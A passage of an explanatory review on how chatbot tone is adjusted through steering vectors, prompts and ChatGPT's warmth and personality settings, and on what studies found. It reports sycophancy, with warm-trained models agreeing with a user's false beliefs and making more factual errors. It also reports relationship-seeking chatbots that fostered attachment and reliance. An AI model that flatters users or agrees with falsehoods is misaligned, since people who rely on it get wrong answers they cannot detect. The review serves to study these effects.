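### Steering against prompting

A user who wants blunter replies can also ask for them. AxBench compared steering with asking in the prompt, across hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two of Google's Gemma models. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the question gets zero.

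Prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning (further training on examples) came second. The team's own new steering method came fairly close to both. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would provide ready-made controls, did worse than subtracting one average from another.

That last result may have been too pessimistic. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled examples to select and name the features, and came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on. They call their work a partial rebuttal. It improves the case for sparse autoencoders, but it does not show that steering is better than prompting, because fine-tuning also trailed prompting in AxBench.

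AxBench mostly tests whether a method can get a concept into a reply. A slider also has to control how much of a trait appears, and a prompt asking for "slightly blunter" may not produce the same change each time. Hoppe and colleagues also argue that instructions lose their influence in long conversations and take up space in the text a model can process, while a steering vector acts on every word. This is plausible, but neither their study nor the steerable chatbot study tested whether steering lasts longer than an instruction. Hoppe and colleagues tested single sentences, and conversations in the chatbot study averaged about five turns.

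People can also combine steering with preferences stated in the prompt. Bo and colleagues added statements such as "I am a night owl" to requests while varying the steering strength. The statements generally shifted the replies toward the stated preference at every strength, although for cost the shift was significant in only one of the five models. The team chose that model for the human study because it responded to both steering and prompting. With a lasting budget setting, a chatbot could respond to "I want to treat myself" by suggesting a meal at the top of the person's usual range instead of a Michelin-starred restaurant.

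The human study can't show whether the steering vector or the interface helped people, because it tested them only together. It lacked a comparison with a slider that changes a hidden written instruction, for example from "suggest budget options" to "suggest luxury options". If that slider worked as well as the steered one, a company could offer the same control without access to the model's activations, which users of closed models do not have. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their prompting chatbot was a weak baseline, since it didn't help people describe what they wanted.

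### Turning comments into preference data

Words can also convey more than a slider position or a choice between two replies. "Keep it under 100 words, but otherwise the blunter the better" gives a limit, a direction and which of them matters more. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such comments to search over parameters. The system tries several settings and asks the user questions about the results. A language model then reads all the user's comments so far and judges, for many pairs of results, which one the user would prefer. The system fits a Gaussian process to these judgments as if the user had made them, and uses it to choose the next settings.

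Suppose a chatbot has written ten replies with different settings, and six of them are under 100 words. Of the 45 possible pairs, the comment above settles the 24 with one short and one long reply and the 15 with two short replies, which the system can rank by bluntness. Only the six pairs of long replies remain undecided. If every ranking of the ten replies was equally likely beforehand, the comment provides about 17 bits of information, while a single comparison provides at most one.

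In ten test problems, including car design and room temperature, LILO found better settings than methods that relied on comparisons. Its lead was largest in the first few of eight rounds and then shrank. One comment per round could be as useful as 8 to 16 comparisons, even though the competing methods received error-free answers. Language models that chose the settings directly from the comments often started well but then improved little, so the search algorithm contributed to LILO's results.

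All the users were simulated by a language model, which received a description of their exact preferences and answered questions accordingly. In the main tests, the same kind of model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, also interpreted the answers, which may have made misunderstandings unusually rare. Real people often cannot describe what they want, which is why hearing-aid designers turned to comparisons. Writing a useful comment can also take more effort than choosing A or B, and Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to compare. They leave studies with people to future work.

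In the test closest to a chatbot, LILO adjusted four settings that control how a language model writes summaries, such as its randomness and maximum length. It matched the best comparison-based search even when that search received the most feedback. The summaries were scored by automatic measures such as readability, so the test shows that LILO can handle text but not that it can learn a reader's taste.

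Neither comments nor comparisons can make up for a missing parameter. The search also can't capture a conditional preference that no single setting expresses, such as "be blunt about my code but gentle about my health". The chatbot can follow both requests if they are in the prompt. One participant in the steerable chatbot study did something similar, using the slider for cost and the conversation for everything else.

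## Warmth and personality settings in assistants used by the public

Users can make ChatGPT's replies warmer or cooler without writing an instruction. OpenAI added this control on December 19, 2025, along with controls for enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each has three options (more, less and default), according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a warmer answer to a request for interview tips opens by encouraging the user, while a cooler one starts with advice to research the company. OpenAI intends cooler replies to be as long and complete as warmer ones.

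Users can also pick a personality, which changes several traits at once. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* listed six besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The seven personalities and the four controls, each with three settings, give 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, and choosing one takes about nine bits of information.

OpenAI states that a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. But the answers in its own examples differ in substance as well as tone, which suggests that style and substance are hard to separate. When a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks, "Am I overthinking this?", the Professional personality replies that they probably are, while the Efficient one replies that nobody can conclude anything without more data. Asked whether a raccoon could learn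 to use a tennis racket, the default personality answers "maybe" and the Candid one "not really". A few examples can't show that the personality caused these differences, because a chatbot's answers vary even when the personality stays the same.

Neither help page explains how a setting acts on the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported that the controls probably extend custom instructions, which users write once to apply to every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lend this some support by calling a January 2026 change to the default personality a "Personality System Prompt Update". If the controls do work through the prompt, they resemble a slider that changes a hidden written instruction, which Bo and colleagues' experiment did not include.

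OpenAI also keeps changing the default style of its Instant models. Between January and May 2026, it announced five changes, making the models more conversational in January and more "measured and grounded" in February. A user who has chosen "more" warmth may therefore get a different amount after each update without changing the setting.

The help pages give no figures on how many people use the settings or which options they choose, but Widex published such figures for its hearing-aid app.

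### What users may change and what stays fixed

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, divides its rules into fixed rules and defaults. Instructions have five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers cannot override the top two. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives help with making a bomb as an example of something a fixed rule forbids. The policy against abuse is only a default, so the chatbot should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted.

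In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This rule still applies at higher warmth settings. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave. Under it, users can change Claude's style through their requests. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change more than users can and may also restrict what their users can change.

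| Behavior | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Softening criticism | Users can ask for extremely blunt, harsh feedback |
| Avoiding profanity | Users can ask for crude language |
| Suggesting professional help to someone who is struggling | Users can turn this off if they just want to vent and show no signs of risk |
| Not acting as the user's friend or partner | Operators can turn such a persona on, for example in a companionship app |
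| Following safety guidelines when discussing suicide | Operators can turn this off, for example for medical providers |
| Not telling white lies | Nobody, apart from role-play and similar requests |
| Not giving serious help with mass-casualty weapons | Nobody |

Under these rules, users have more freedom to remove warmth than to add a relationship, because Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more careful with requests that unlock behavior than with requests for caution. They also distinguish warmth from flattery. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude should not simply claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight gives the owner clarity they didn't have at the time.

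Both companies therefore treat tone as adjustable, but honesty or safety as something users can't change. This works only if changing the tone doesn't affect the fixed behavior, which the documents cannot guarantee. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when people use a friendlier or more distant chatbot for weeks. They made a steering vector for relationship-seeking, which covered humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of caring about the user. They applied it to an open model with 70 billion weights at five strengths from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (intensely social). In a preliminary test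 with 297 people, the model's relationship-seeking rose steadily with the vector's strength, and its text stayed coherent.

The main experiment randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five strengths. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The team also randomized whether participants discussed emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

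The table compares people who had a positive strength with those who had a negative one. Scales run from 0 to 100, except for the two health measures.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
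| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Liking and attachment both peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and fell off at 1. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

liking = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

where λ is now the steering strength. They found a positive b₁ and negative b₂ and b₃. With invented values of 60, 8, −4 and −5, the curve gives 53 at a strength of −1, about 56 at −0.5, 60 at 0, 62 at 0.5 and 59 at 1. The first term raises liking as the chatbot gets friendlier, and the other two outweigh it once the friendliness becomes excessive. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human.

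Existing chatbots are fairly close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, and scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a steering strength of 0.28.

The chatbot's friendliness had almost no effect on emotional health, measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect at this level of use. But participants had only twenty conversations of five to ten minutes each, less than three and a half hours in total, and the average could be near zero because some people benefited while others were harmed. The study sampled the general population, so it provides little evidence about people in a crisis or those who talk to a chatbot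 for hours a day.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotions group was no worse off and the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time without doing direct harm. This interpretation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people to the one-month or single-conversation study.

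### Letting momentary preference pick the strength

Kirk's participants did not choose how strongly their chatbots sought a relationship, but their ratings show how first impressions could mislead a company. After the first conversation, participants rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than distant ones. After the twentieth, the gap was only four points, because people had gradually tired of the friendly versions and come to like the distant ones more. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would disappear after a little over six weeks.

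A search based on first impressions would therefore exaggerate how much people gain from a friendly chatbot. It could still pick the right side, since the friendly versions were still ahead after a month. More seriously, the setting people liked best also produced the most attachment, which they may not have considered when rating a conversation. A moderately friendly chatbot is a reasonable choice for someone who wants pleasant conversations, though the pleasure will probably fade a little. This evidence suggests it would do little or nothing to make them less lonely.

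Asking people again after a month would not fully solve this, because the setting may have changed what they want. Participants with friendlier chatbots became more interested in AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Similarly, hearing-aid users who started at a high volume settled on a higher volume than those who started low.

Some of the evidence for growing attachment is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, somewhat more steeply with friendlier chatbots. But it rose mainly in the last week, so the approaching loss of access could explain much of the increase. At the end of the study, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly chatbots, but many people said goodbye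 to the coldest version, and the friendly and distant groups did not differ significantly overall.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. In 23% of cases, sadness rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a sign of dependency. But liking fell for 41% of people and sadness rose for 68%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% would show this pattern by chance, more than the 23% observed. A more informative comparison is between randomly assigned groups. About one more person in 23 showed the pattern with friendly chatbots than with distant ones. The difference was about one in 11 between friendly chatbots discussing emotions and distant ones discussing politics.

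These results don't carry over directly to ChatGPT's warmth control. OpenAI describes more warmth as sounding sincere, kind and friendly, whereas Kirk's vector also made the model claim experiences and feelings. A company could offer the friendly tone without those claims if its method of adding warmth separates the two.

### Warmer models make more factual errors

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether a warmer style affects accuracy. An expanded version appeared in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). The team had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, GPT-4o itself and four open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, to imitate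 the rewritten replies.

The researchers checked that the training had worked by measuring how much more probable each model's text was after the words "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. The researchers then tested the original and warm models with 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. In some versions of the questions, they added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief.

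| Questions | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| All four, average after statistical adjustment | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so a seven-point increase is large. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the averages are lower.

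Part of the problem is sycophancy. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. But warm models also made more errors when the user had stated no belief. In the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, a warm model entertains the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, which most models reject.

Almost any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the condition. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was significant in 79% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the warm style contributed to the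 errors, not just the extra training. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in their error rate from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

One weakness is that GPT-4o may have softened some facts while making the replies warmer, in which case the models learned inaccuracy directly from their training data. The team checked a random sample of 50 rewritten replies, but if 2% of all the replies had contained such a change, a sample that size would have included none of them more than a third of the time. The cold rewrites don't rule this out, because a model asked to be direct is less likely to soften facts.

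The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and math, except that the smallest one scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. So even if OpenAI is right that a personality leaves ChatGPT's abilities and safety rules unchanged, a warm setting could still make its answers less accurate. A model may be able to give the correct answer but give a more agreeable one in conversation.

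### Warmth from a prompt or a steering vector

ChatGPT's settings probably work through written instructions, so Ibrahim and colleagues' test of prompting is more relevant to them than their main experiment. They gave three of the original models a system prompt asking for warmth, without extra training. Errors generally increased, but by less than after training and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest increases came when users stated false beliefs, reaching 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

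These figures may not apply to current assistants. The newest commercial model in the study was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI has since trained its models directly against sycophancy. A carefully written instruction that asks for kindness without agreement might also do less harm. OpenAI's help pages for the settings include no error rates, so users cannot check.

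Ibrahim and colleagues did not test steering vectors, but a warmth vector is likely to have the same side effect if the warm examples used to make it also agree with people more often. Kirk's participants found friendly and distant chatbots equally helpful, but this is weak evidence about accuracy, because people can't mark down a chatbot for errors they don't notice. Running Ibrahim's questions through Kirk's model at all five steering strengths would test for the side effect without new participants.

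The side effect is likely whichever method a company uses if either of two explanations is right. People often tell white lies or avoid contradicting each other to be kind, so the human writing that models learn from may link warmth with agreement. Human raters may also reward warmth over correctness during preference training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who are warm and still disagree, such as skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether these approaches would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

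### The case for letting adults choose warmth

Adults may reasonably prefer a warm assistant even if it makes more mistakes. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27%, someone who asks it ten factual questions a week gets, on average, fewer than one extra wrong answer a week. A person who mostly wants company or help with a difficult letter may readily accept that. OpenAI lists users' freedom to customize the assistant among its main principles, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives, including risky ones.

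Many people also want this kind of conversation. A third of Kirk's 2,028 participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of those had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. A company that offered only a cold assistant would deprive them of something they value, and Kirk's experiment gave no sign that this would improve their health.

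This argument depends on people knowing what they give up. Exoskeleton wearers could not feel most energy savings, and chatbot users are even less likely to notice a wrong answer to a question they couldn't answer themselves. Askell and colleagues consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The same test would suit a warmth setting. A company could show users how often each option gives wrong answers and see whether they keep their choice.

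The choice is also harder to defend when it applies everywhere. ChatGPT's personality setting affects all of a user's conversations, including existing ones, so someone who chose Friendly for company will also get it when asking about a drug dose. OpenAI already stops personalities from affecting code and email drafts unless the user asks. It could make a similar exception for medical questions, but people may most want warmth when they are upset about a symptom, and Ibrahim's results suggest that this is when it does the most damage.

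### A control that a company can test and cap

A visible warmth setting makes side effects easier to find because testers can ask the same questions at each position and compare the answers. Side effects were harder to isolate in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes.

A company would need about 500 questions at each of two settings to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 27.4%, an effect as large as Ibrahim's. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 questions at each setting, which is still manageable when a computer marks the answers. Testing all 567 combinations of ChatGPT's settings with 6,500 questions each would take 3.7 million answers, so a company would probably test each control separately and then check the combinations most likely to cause problems, such as a Friendly personality with added warmth and enthusiasm.

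The company could then remove or limit any setting that raises errors too much. A limit on errors or on agreement with false beliefs would let users choose any setting that stays within it, much like the output limit on over-the-counter hearing aids. A limit on warmth alone would be less precise, because one model might stay accurate at a level of warmth that makes another unreliable.

However, a chatbot company can measure error rates only on questions with known answers. Emotional reliance is even harder to limit, because it develops over weeks and can't be detected from a single reply. Kirk and colleagues could detect it because they randomly assigned the strengths and followed people for a month. A company could do the same with volunteers before adding a warmer option. Data on its existing users' choices would be a poor substitute, since people who choose a warmer assistant may already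 be lonelier than other users.
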